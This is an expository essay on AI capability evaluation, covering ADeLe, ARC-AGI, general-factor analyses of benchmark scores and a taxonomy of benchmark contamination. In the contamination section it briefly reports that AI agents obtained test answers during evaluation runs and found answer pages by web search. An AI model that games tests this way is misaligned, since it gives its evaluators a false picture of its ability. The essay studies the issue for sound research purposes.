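ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", starts by rating questions on 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2026, and the ADeLe Team has summarised the method and results. Experts wrote a rubric for each scale, which annotators use to rate how much of an ability a question demands. Sixteen of the scales cover attention, comprehension, expression, abstraction, three aspects of metacognition (roughly, knowing what one knows), understanding other minds, logical, quantitative and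 spatial reasoning, and five areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the task is and how long it would take a person.

The team then ran 15 language models on the rated questions and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale. A model might get nearly everything right at low levels of logical demand and almost nothing right at high ones. The level at which its success rate drops shows its ability on that scale, and its results on all 18 scales make up its profile. Researchers have long disputed whether AI can reason, and the ADeLe Team concludes that it can, up to a level that differs between models.

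To predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, a program compares the question's demands with the model's profile. The team reports the program's accuracy as an AUROC, which is the chance that the program predicts a higher probability of success for a question the model gets right than for one it gets wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. Across the 15 models, the AUROC averages about 0.82 for new questions from tasks the program had already seen and about 0.80 for tasks it had not seen. The best result on unseen tasks was 0.85, for GPT-4o.

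The small drop matters more than the level, because a claim of general capability is supposed to allow extrapolation to untested tasks. Neither Legg and Hutter nor Hendrycks and colleagues report a comparable test of their definitions. The ADeLe Team also used the same ratings to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks were meant to test with those their questions required. The overlap was 40% for the best benchmark and 0% for nine of them.

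If a model has memorised the answer to a question that demands a lot of reasoning, its success raises the reasoning estimate in its ADeLe profile. The first version of ADeLe also covers only text, and the strongest of the 15 models is OpenAI's o1, from 2024. The team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since, so the predictions would need checking again on those.

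### ARC-AGI, from grids to games

The best-known series of tests is based on Chollet's definition. Each puzzle in the first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, with a "before" and an "after" in each pair. The solver must work out the rule that turns one into the other, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. To avoid testing acquired knowledge, Chollet excluded words and even arrows, and allowed the puzzles to assume only what developmental psychologists think people are born with: a sense that objects hold together and persist, a sense that agents pursue goals, and a basic grasp of small numbers and geometry.

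People solve about two-thirds of the public evaluation puzzles on average. The best program in the first public competition, in 2020, solved about a fifth of the hidden ones. Reasoning models have since improved so much that *PotARCin* (2026) describes the test as nearly saturated. The paper examines whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule well enough to use it in closely related problems, which the original score does not measure.

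ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules that were harder to find by brute-force computing. At least two human testers had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while leading AI models scored in the low single digits. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on the private test set. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

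In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page describes the earlier versions as tests of "passive" intelligence, because the solver receives all the evidence at the start. In the games, a player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all the games, but leading models scored below 1% at launch.

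Six months later, that gap had largely closed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with the second setup, according to Faisal.

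OpenAI had already criticized the standard setup in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are general settings, unlike the hand-crafted harness that raised Opus 4.6's score. At least some of the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore resulted from discarding the models' reasoning rather than from an inability to learn the games.

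### Did the scores come from practising the format?

On a sceptical reading of this history, each version tested a type of puzzle, and developers learned to train for it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Developers can practise on similar puzzles even when the test items are private.

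There is good evidence that the sceptics are at least partly right about the first version. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small neural network from scratch for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The network learned only from ARC puzzles, including the worked examples that come with the evaluation puzzles. It solved 44% of the public evaluation set but cannot do anything other than ARC puzzles. The same approach got 7% on ARC-AGI-2, so the second version was much harder to solve this way.

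But specialised methods have also raised scores on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for things like objects and shapes. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. In Chollet's terms, part of that score came from prior knowledge. The jump from 24% to 91% in the competition came after teams had spent a year working on this specific format.

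The top systems are harder to classify. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system, built around an openly available language model, that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard and 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 one. In the games, its agents test guesses about the rules a few moves at a time and write down what they have confirmed or ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so this looks like learning a new task on the spot, which is what Chollet wanted to measure. However, one submission in each track used a model further trained by trial and error on records from the same software setup, and Frieder attributes the results to many separate engineering choices. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, which counts against the sceptics, but outsiders can't check how many similar games it practised on.

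In 2019 Chollet criticised CoinRun, a video game that researchers used to test AI agents on unfamiliar levels, because new levels of a known game are just new samples of a known task. A sceptic could say the same about new ARC puzzles, which use a grid format that developers have studied for years. Chollet's defenders can answer that every ARC puzzle has its own rule. But Vakde points out that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so developers can prepare a system for those concepts even if it has never encountered the particular combination.

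ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, can defend them whatever the outcome of this argument, because its stated aim is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that could acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person. When AI masters one version, the designers look for another kind of task that is easy for people but hard for AI, and build the next version on that. The foundation also reports cost alongside accuracy, to stop developers from raising their scores simply by spending more on computing power. This precaution is reasonable because *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found efficiency gaps of more than a thousandfold between systems with similar accuracy.

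The reply justifies making new versions, but it concedes that a high score doesn't prove general capability. It also leaves out how much practice a system had before the test, which is the quantity that matters most in Chollet's definition. The cost of a test run and the number of moves in a game measure only how efficiently the system performed during the test. Scores at launch come closer to what Chollet had in mind, because developers have had little time to prepare for the new format. AI did badly at launch on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and the first results on the next version will be more informative than another point or two on the current one.

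## The general factor in benchmark scores

The definitions of general capability discussed so far start from a choice of which tasks count. Researchers can also start with existing scores and examine how they correlate across benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on others. The correlations are strong enough that one number can summarize dozens of benchmark scores with fairly little loss, but it is much less clear that this number measures an ability.

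### Extracting one factor from many tests

The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on other kinds, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He attributed this to a single hidden variable, *g*, for general intelligence. The correlations have since been found in many populations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one dimension typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, and that *g* predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

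Psychologists find such a variable with factor analysis. In its simplest form, it assumes that a person's score on test $j$ is

$$x_j = \lambda_j g + e_j .$$

Here $x_j$ and $g$ each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly test $j$ depends on the general factor, and $e_j$ is everything specific to that test, including luck. If the $e_j$ are uncorrelated with $g$ and with each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

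Suppose arithmetic and vocabulary scores correlate 0.72, arithmetic and puzzles 0.63, and vocabulary and puzzles 0.56. Then the square of arithmetic's loading must be $0.72 \times 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81$, which makes the loading 0.9. The other two loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary and 0.7 for puzzles. Squaring each loading gives the share of variation in that test that the factor accounts for (81%, 64% and 49%), or about 65% on average. Three correlations can nearly always produce three loadings, so checking the idea of a single factor requires more tests. With ten tests, for example, just ten loadings have to account for 45 correlations.

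Many AI studies use a close relative, principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the total variation as possible. Unlike factor analysis, it makes no separate allowance for error in each test. If $K$ tests all correlate $r$ with one another, and $r$ is not negative, the first component captures a share of

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K} .$$

When five tests all correlate at 0.8 with each other, the first principal component explains 84% of the variance in scores. It would still explain 20% if the tests were uncorrelated, and with few test-takers, chance raises that share well above 20%. Researchers therefore often run the same analysis on random data and keep only the components that are larger than chance would produce.

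Correlations between test scores don't establish what *g* is. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that they could arise without any general ability if each test drew on a sample of many small abilities and the samples overlapped. Krakauer separates *psychometric* g, a statistical regularity that almost everyone accepts, from *psychological* g, a real capacity that causes the regularity. Psychologists have tested people for more than a century and still dispute whether psychological g exists.

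### How strongly AI benchmarks correlate

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes an early study of AI models by Ilić and Gignac (2024). They took 3,862 entries from a public leaderboard for openly available models and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. Scores on different tests correlated 0.73 on average, and one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac had set out to find separate factors resembling human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get that structure to fit the data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

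A benchmark's subject seems to make little difference to how it ranks models. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models they have in common, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This gap of 0.11 is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure distinct abilities (discriminant validity), which makes it harder to interpret a mathematics benchmark as a measure of mathematical ability in particular.

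Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on nearly any test, so benchmarks tend to agree when the models span many years. Krakauer estimated the size of this effect for 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component captured 90% of the variation in the raw scores. After he subtracted the part of each score that a model's release date predicted, it still captured 77%, so shared progress over time explains only part of the factor.

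Krakauer also argues that the factor has been weakening. On four benchmarks (MMLU, two mathematics tests and a coding test), the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four models after that. He attributes this to laboratories first following the same approach of larger models and more data, then beginning to specialise in reasoning, coding and tool use.

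The explanation is plausible, but the last figure can't support it. By a rough calculation, four unrelated tests given to only four models would produce a first component of around 60% by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test and treats the result as descriptive. Saturation could also cause a decline, because by late 2024 the best models were near the ceiling on MMLU and the easier mathematics test, where small differences are largely noise. When Krakauer pooled all the models released up to each date, the first component of the same four benchmarks stayed above 90%. The drop from 92% to 80% is based on slightly more data, but it still compares only eight models with seven.

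### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If one dimension captures most of the variation, it should be possible to give each model a single score. But old and new models are rarely tested on the same benchmarks, because saturated benchmarks can't separate new models and old models score near zero on hard new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) addresses this by linking benchmarks through the models that have been tested on more than one of them. Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

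The method adapts item response theory, which psychologists developed for exam questions. In an item response model, a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. The index treats a whole benchmark as though it were one question:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

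$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every predicted score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

A small example with two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, shows how the linking works:

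1. Set the difficulty of an old benchmark, X, at 0.
2. Model A scores 27% on X. Since $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$, its capability is −1. Model B scores 88%, and $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, so its capability is 2.
3. Model B also takes a newer benchmark, Y, and scores 50%. The difficulty of Y must therefore be 2.
4. Model C has taken only Y, and scores 73%. Since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, it is one unit above Y's difficulty, at 3.

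The equation therefore places model C four units above model A, although they have no test in common. It also predicts that C would score about 95% on X, which could be checked by running C on X.

Real scores never fit this neatly, so Epoch AI's software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models well within a narrow range of capability but is useless outside it. With a slope of 2, a model's score rises from 12% to 88% as its capability goes from one unit below the benchmark's difficulty to one unit above. With a slope of 0.5, the score rises only from 38% to 62%.

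Epoch AI listed 41 component benchmarks in its mid-2026 documentation. A model needs results on at least four to get an index value. The final step rescales the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These numbers were chosen for convenience, like the average IQ of 100. New results change the whole fit, so a model's value can move slightly even if nobody has retested it.

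### A shared ability or a shared budget

Scores can correlate strongly without any shared ability. Suppose language models had just three skills (writing code, recalling chemistry and translating Welsh) and training in one never helped with another. Customers want all three, so a developer with more money spends more on each. A model's score on skill $j$ is then $t + e_j$, where $t$ depends on the developer's budget and $e_j$ on how well the training in that skill went. If $t$ has a variance of 4 across models and each $e_j$ has a variance of 1, the scores on any two skills have a correlation of $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. Factor analysis would find a general factor that accounts for 80% of the variation in scores, but this factor would reflect developers' budgets.

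A single ability that contributed to all three skills could produce the same table of scores. Telling the two cases apart requires changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. If a developer gave a model more chemistry training and its Welsh improved too, that would be evidence of a shared ability. Subtracting the effect of release date, as Krakauer did, is not enough, because two laboratories that release models in the same month can have very different budgets.

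Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls these two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, many abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because developers work on each one. The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, whereas early large language models, trained only to predict loosely selected text, overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

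Epoch AI examined the variation in benchmark scores that remains after removing the general dimension. In the data behind its index, the general dimension accounts for about half the variation, and nearly all the rest looks like noise, except for a second component of borderline significance. Models score high on this second component if they are better than their general level would suggest at office work, operating a computer and the factory-building game Factorio, and worse at interpreting video and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

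Epoch AI takes this as evidence for the contingent reading, though it admits the evidence is thin. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on models that carry out tasks by themselves, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, the analysis estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, which could blur or exaggerate a small component. A deep ability is also compatible with specialisation, just as *g* in people doesn't prevent one bright student from choosing law and another physics. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy separate material for each industry if training on one carried over to the others. This is also inconclusive, because the specialised training might improve unrelated skills.

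The two readings imply different forecasts. If the general factor is contingent, someone has to fund every gain on every benchmark, so broad progress continues only as long as the investment does. If it is deep, some of the progress happens without funding aimed at it.

### Does the factor just track model size?

Another possible explanation for the factor is model size, the number of adjustable parameters in a network. Larger models generally predict text better and score higher on most tests. Kearns suspected that earlier studies had mistaken size for an ability. He tested this on 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, using 19 sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, on tasks ranging from counting objects to detecting sarcasm.

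In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. A curve based on the logarithm of model size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then built an alternative, the structured capabilities model, in which size influences several capabilities and those capabilities determine the scores. It also replaces straight-line relationships with S-shaped ones, because scores flatten near their minimum and maximum. With these changes, the dominant factor split into three large ones, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns associates the first with simple counting and parsing, the second with reasoning and a feel for meaning, and the third with keeping track of many steps. He concludes that size created the illusion of a single general factor.

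Kearns's own results don't quite support that. When he made only the second change, using S-shaped curves without information about size, the dominant factor broke up in almost the same way (41%, 37% and 14%). So the split seems to come from the shape of the curves rather than accounting for size. More than half the variation in the original factor was also unrelated to size. And when he subtracted the effect of size from the scores directly, the average rank correlation between the tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which leaves a good deal of correlation for a general factor to explain.

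To test the new structured model, Kearns hid one of the 19 sets of questions at a time and used capabilities estimated from the other 18 to predict the scores of the top fifth of models on the hidden set. The new model did better than an existing method based on principal components on 12 of the 19 sets, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47, but a difference this size could easily be chance ($p = 0.637$). The new model does balance fit and simplicity better by two standard measures.

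In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used data on more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. They compared six possible structures and preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. The general factor rose very consistently with model size. Hardy and colleagues treat size as increasing general capability, whereas Kearns treats the factor as a stand-in for size.

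A correlation between the factor and size fits both interpretations, so it doesn't show which is right. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, children with bigger feet read better because age increases both, not because the two share an underlying ability. Older pupils are also better at reading, arithmetic and drawing, and a factor that closely tracked their age could still reflect mental growth that helps with all three.

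The benchmark-specific factors are more informative. After accounting for the general factor, Hardy and colleagues found that model size had no clear effect on the ability to follow precise formatting instructions. That ability depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the model. Some of the same tuning was associated with worse results on a benchmark of reasoning about stories. This looks more like the contingent world, at least for these two skills.

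These studies also have fewer independent cases than their sample sizes suggest. Many entries on the leaderboard are modified copies or blends of a few base models, so thousands of entries may reflect the choices of a few dozen developers. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, ranking models by the general factor instead of the published average kept the overall order broadly similar, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%.

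### A scale without a natural unit

If the factor does reflect something general, Epoch AI's index would show which of two models has more of it, but not necessarily how much more. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of these steps comes from the choice of curve, not from the models. There is a physical reason to treat Celsius degrees as equal steps of temperature, but no theory of intelligence gives a similar reason for points on the index.

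The example with models A, B and C shows how serious this is. Their capabilities were −1, 2 and 3, so the step from A to B was three times the step from B to C. Now replace every capability and difficulty with its exponential, writing $C' = e^{C}$ and $D' = e^{D}$. The equation becomes

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{(C'_m)^{\alpha_b}}{(C'_m)^{\alpha_b} + (D'_b)^{\alpha_b}},$$

which predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. But the three capabilities are now about 0.4, 7.4 and 20.1, and the step from A to B is little more than half the step from B to C. No benchmark result could ever favour one version over the other. The order of the models survives the change, but claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down may not.

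The evaluation organisation METR reports a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, timed on human experts, that the model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched its capability index, it found that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so steady growth on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If these figures measured amounts of capability, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe.

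The choice of benchmarks can also distort the index. Progress on the index appeared to speed up in mid-2024, around when the first reasoning models were released. But from 2024 onwards researchers also introduced many new mathematics and coding benchmarks, which separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. The fitting procedure can correct for differences in sharpness only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, and real benchmarks follow it only roughly. *General capability* presents the new benchmarks as a possible explanation for the acceleration. The index can also overestimate the capability of a model whose developer trained it specifically for the benchmarks in the index.

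### Predicting scores on other tests

A defender of the general factor can accept most of these objections and reply that a measure is worth having if it predicts something. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this reply in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They collected the answers of 65 AI models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, and fitted an item response model with one general factor and several narrower ones. The item response model used a new AI model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions to predict that AI model's scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. With 128 questions, the error was below 6 points.

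That result from only 16 questions would be impossible if performance on different tasks were unrelated. However, the version with several dimensions predicted better than the version with one, so the result doesn't show that a single number is enough. Krumdick and colleagues also didn't test Epoch AI's index, which uses whole benchmark scores instead of individual answers. The 112 tasks were new only in that the program had no results on them from the new model. It did have results from 55 other models on every one. ADeLe's predictions from rated demands, described earlier, faced a harder test in this respect because they covered tasks that were entirely new to the program.

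Accurate prediction is also consistent with both the deep and contingent readings. In the example with code, chemistry and Welsh, a model's chemistry score would predict its Welsh score very well as long as developers kept funding both. The prediction would fail for a developer that dropped Welsh, or for a fourth skill that nobody had thought to train. Epoch AI therefore suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. But outsiders can't see a model's training data, so it is hard for them to know what counts as unusual for that model.

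Haznitrama and colleagues tried something close to this, using three tests that neuropsychologists give to people. The combined score correlated 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep reading would predict. But scores on one of the three tests, which involves completing a pattern in a grid of pictures, correlated only 0.09 with that average and 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns. The first comparison included only ten models and the last only six, so the results don't give much support to either reading.

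## What counts as contamination

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates contamination with two students who both score 92% on the same exam. One worked out every answer, and the other had seen the answer key beforehand. A school could at least look into how the students prepared, but outsiders can't look into how most language models were trained.

An answer key is also an unusually clear case. A model may instead have been exposed to a reworded version of the question, the article it was based on, or many exercises of the same type. All of these can count as contamination if they help the model reach the answer, as Angulo and colleagues put it, "by a route other than the capability claimed". Evaluators therefore need to say which ability a score is supposed to show before they can decide whether it is contaminated.

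### Five routes to an answer

There are five kinds of contamination. Four occur in training, when the data contains the item, the evidence behind it, the event that later settled its answer, or many similar items. The fifth occurs when information reaches the system during the test. A question distinguishes each kind from the next.

Contamination is *direct* when the benchmark item itself was in the training data. This typically happens when a developer collects text from across the web and that text includes a public benchmark. If keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure, the contamination is direct.

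Contamination that keeping a benchmark private would not have prevented may be *derivative*, meaning that the training data contained the source of a test item. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics benchmark built from published case reports. A model trained on those reports can connect a patient's symptoms with the gene named in the report, even if nobody outside the project has seen the questions.

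Contamination is *temporal* when a model is asked to predict something its training data already report. Suppose an item gives a model some old evidence and asks it to predict which gene causes a disease. If researchers have since identified the gene, and the model's training data extend past the discovery, the model can answer from memory, so the item no longer tests forecasting.

Contamination is *distributional* when the training data contain nothing about a particular item but include many items built the same way. Models that do well on newly written mathematics word problems often fail when someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. A model that had reasoned through the original problem should handle all three changes.

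Finally, contamination is *acquired* if the model got the answer during the test. This mostly concerns agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a blog post for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that agents have obtained answers this way, though in well under 1% of the runs that Hamin and Edelman, who wrote it, searched. Acquired contamination affects a single run rather than the benchmark itself, so the same items can give a sound result with the network switched off and a worthless one with it on. The people who wrote the benchmark therefore can't vouch for scores that others obtain with it.

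### What a private test set leaves open

Developers of benchmarks often keep some items unpublished, and this does work against direct contamination as long as nobody leaks them. It has no effect on case reports that are already on the web, on news of a scientific discovery, or on textbooks full of similar exercises. Angulo and colleagues put the five kinds in an order in which each one gets past the usual remedy for the one before:

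| Kind | Usual remedy | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Keep the items and answers private | Public material from which the items were written |
| Derivative | Check where items come from; write items that combine several sources | Later events that settle the answer |
| Temporal | Ask about matters still open when training ended | New items on an old template |
| Distributional | Vary the names, numbers and irrelevant details; generate fresh items | Answers found during the test |
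| Acquired | Isolate the system and review its records | Failures of the isolation itself |

Keeping test items private closes the direct route and also makes answers harder to acquire, because an agent can't download an answer key that nobody has posted. But the agent might still find the published case report, or the answer in files someone left in the test environment. An item stops being private, for this purpose, as soon as it is reachable online.

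### Reworded, translated and independently written items

A reworded item counts as direct contamination, because the original must have been exposed before anyone could reword it. Rewording may defeat software that looks for matching text, but the exposure is still harmful. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items brought a fairly small model up to the level of GPT-4.

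Training on a translated test set also counts as contamination. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models on translated test sets, which raised the models' scores and evaded the detection methods of the time. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) describes a similar experiment with Arabic versions of English benchmarks, and all four models scored higher on the original MMLU questions.

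MMLU largely tests knowledge, so a model can legitimately answer from memory if it remembers the subject rather than the exam. A model that learned US GDP per capita in 1850 from an Arabic history book deserves its point on a question about it. Memorising the exam is different because each question stands in for many facts that the examiner had no room to include. Someone who has read the history book probably knows a good number of those facts, whereas someone who has memorised the question and its answer may know only the one.

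Asking whether keeping a benchmark private would have kept an item out of the training data works less well when somebody else wrote the same item independently. MBPP is a benchmark of short programming tasks, one of which is to write a function that flattens a nested list. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reports another solution to that task in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose data are public. Programmers often write such functions, so keeping MBPP private would probably not have kept this one out. The paper calls a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, wherever the example came from. By that standard, every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate.

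Semantic duplicates are hard to place in the taxonomy. Angulo and colleagues list the work on them under distributional contamination, which fits the privacy question. But a duplicate contains information about a particular item, so by that criterion it is direct contamination.

It is also debatable whether seeing a standard exercise in training should count as contamination, since people learn to program from such exercises. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on duplicates of half a benchmark could raise scores on the other half, but mostly did not help on related benchmarks. If the model had become a better programmer or reasoner, one would expect some improvement on those too. However, the related benchmarks were not ideal for this comparison. On one, a set of detective puzzles, the model scored near chance, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up.

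### The student who practised past papers

Definitions differ most on whether training on similar items counts as contamination. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, count material derived from a test item, including paraphrases, translations and discussions. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, also include "domain-level" contamination, in which a model trains on other items from the same distribution as the test. This definition is too broad to identify a fault, because it covers the standard method of machine learning. It would apply to the student with the past papers and to almost every program tested on MNIST, whose training and test images come from roughly the same distribution.

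Schools have had this problem for much longer. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) describes an exam as a sparse sample of what the examiner wants to measure, and distinguishes several ways of preparing for it. More or better teaching should raise both scores and mastery. Coaching, as Koretz uses the term, targets incidental features of the exam. For example, one American test-preparation book suggested memorising the most common whole-number solutions to Pythagoras's theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5. A student who does this can answer questions that use those numbers without being able to apply the theorem to a triangle with sides of 5 and 7.

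An exam score can also mislead when students have properly learned everything on the exam. Suppose a syllabus has ten equally important topics, the exam always covers the same four, and a class would get 60% on any of them. The teacher then moves teaching time from the six untested topics to the four tested ones. Students now get 90% on the tested topics and would get 40% on the rest. Their exam score has risen by 30 points, but their average over the whole syllabus is still $(4 \times 90 + 6 \times 40)/10 = 60\%$. Koretz calls this reallocation. No single answer is misleading, but the total overstates how much of the subject the students know.

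Both effects depend on the exam being predictable. Koretz pointed out in a 2008 interview with Education Week that preparation can inflate scores only if people know something about the coming test. Practice on past papers is harmless if the exam draws freely on the whole syllabus. But if the same templates return every year with new numbers, a high score may show only that the student knows the templates, as with distributional contamination in a benchmark.

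Angulo and colleagues suggest a similar test for models. Before scoring, the tester chooses changes to the test items that should not matter to someone with the ability, such as new names or numbers. The tester then reports results on both the original and the altered items. A gap larger than chance would explain is evidence of distributional contamination, though not proof.

### Case reports and web searches

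If a medical exam score is supposed to show that a model knows the medical literature, training on the case reports behind the exam is simply study. Doctors read case reports too, and a hospital choosing a medical model would presumably want one that had read them. But if the score is offered as evidence that the model can diagnose a patient nobody has written about, recalling a published diagnosis bypasses the ability being tested. Bean and colleagues note that for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as the answer, so memorising part of a solution, or closely related material, can undermine a result even if no item has leaked.

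When an agent can search the web, looking things up is part of the ability being tested, so the problem is deciding which things it may look up. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on six sets of medical questions. It distinguishes search results that point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question's wording or source passage without the answer, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. On MedMCQA, an older collection of medical exam questions, one agent reached a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions tested.

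Copying from an answer key is not research, but finding a question's source passage is less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues count it as leakage because it narrows the search and lets the agent skip some of the intended reasoning. That is fair if the score is supposed to measure medical reasoning, but a physician who found an article describing the exact case at hand would have done good research. Finding the passage also didn't clearly help. On MedMCQA, the agent got 62% of questions right when it found the question's context without the answer, against 84% when it found only links related to the benchmark. Perhaps it found these passages mostly on hard questions, where it had to search for longer.

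A model can answer questions in a web search test from memory. BrowseComp is a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, without search tools, still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. When the researchers gave it a search engine from which they had removed every document that supported the right answer, its score fell to 8.0%. They conclude that agents often guess from memory and use the web to confirm the guess.

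Knowledge that would earn full marks on MMLU therefore distorts the result on BrowseComp. *LiveBrowseComp* calls this "not merely data contamination", because a model with broad knowledge can answer without having seen the items or anything derived from them. Angulo and colleagues' definition seems to include this case, since the answer did not come from searching. The narrower usage is more practical for a developer, who can try to remove leaked items from the training data but can hardly remove general knowledge. For someone judging how well the agent searches, a score that came from memory is misleading whether or not it is called contamination.

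### Practice, tampering and test recognition

Training on the test task, a term Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use for any use of knowledge about the test during training, overlaps with distributional contamination but is not identical to it. For example, a developer might add exam-style questions and answers to the training data, or choose the collection of text that produces better benchmark scores. The researchers compare this to athletes training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban altitude training afterwards, and other athletes took it up. The proposal mentioned earlier, to give every model equal practice before a comparison, follows the same logic. Giving every model the test answers would not fix the comparison, which is a good reason to distinguish practice from leaked answers.

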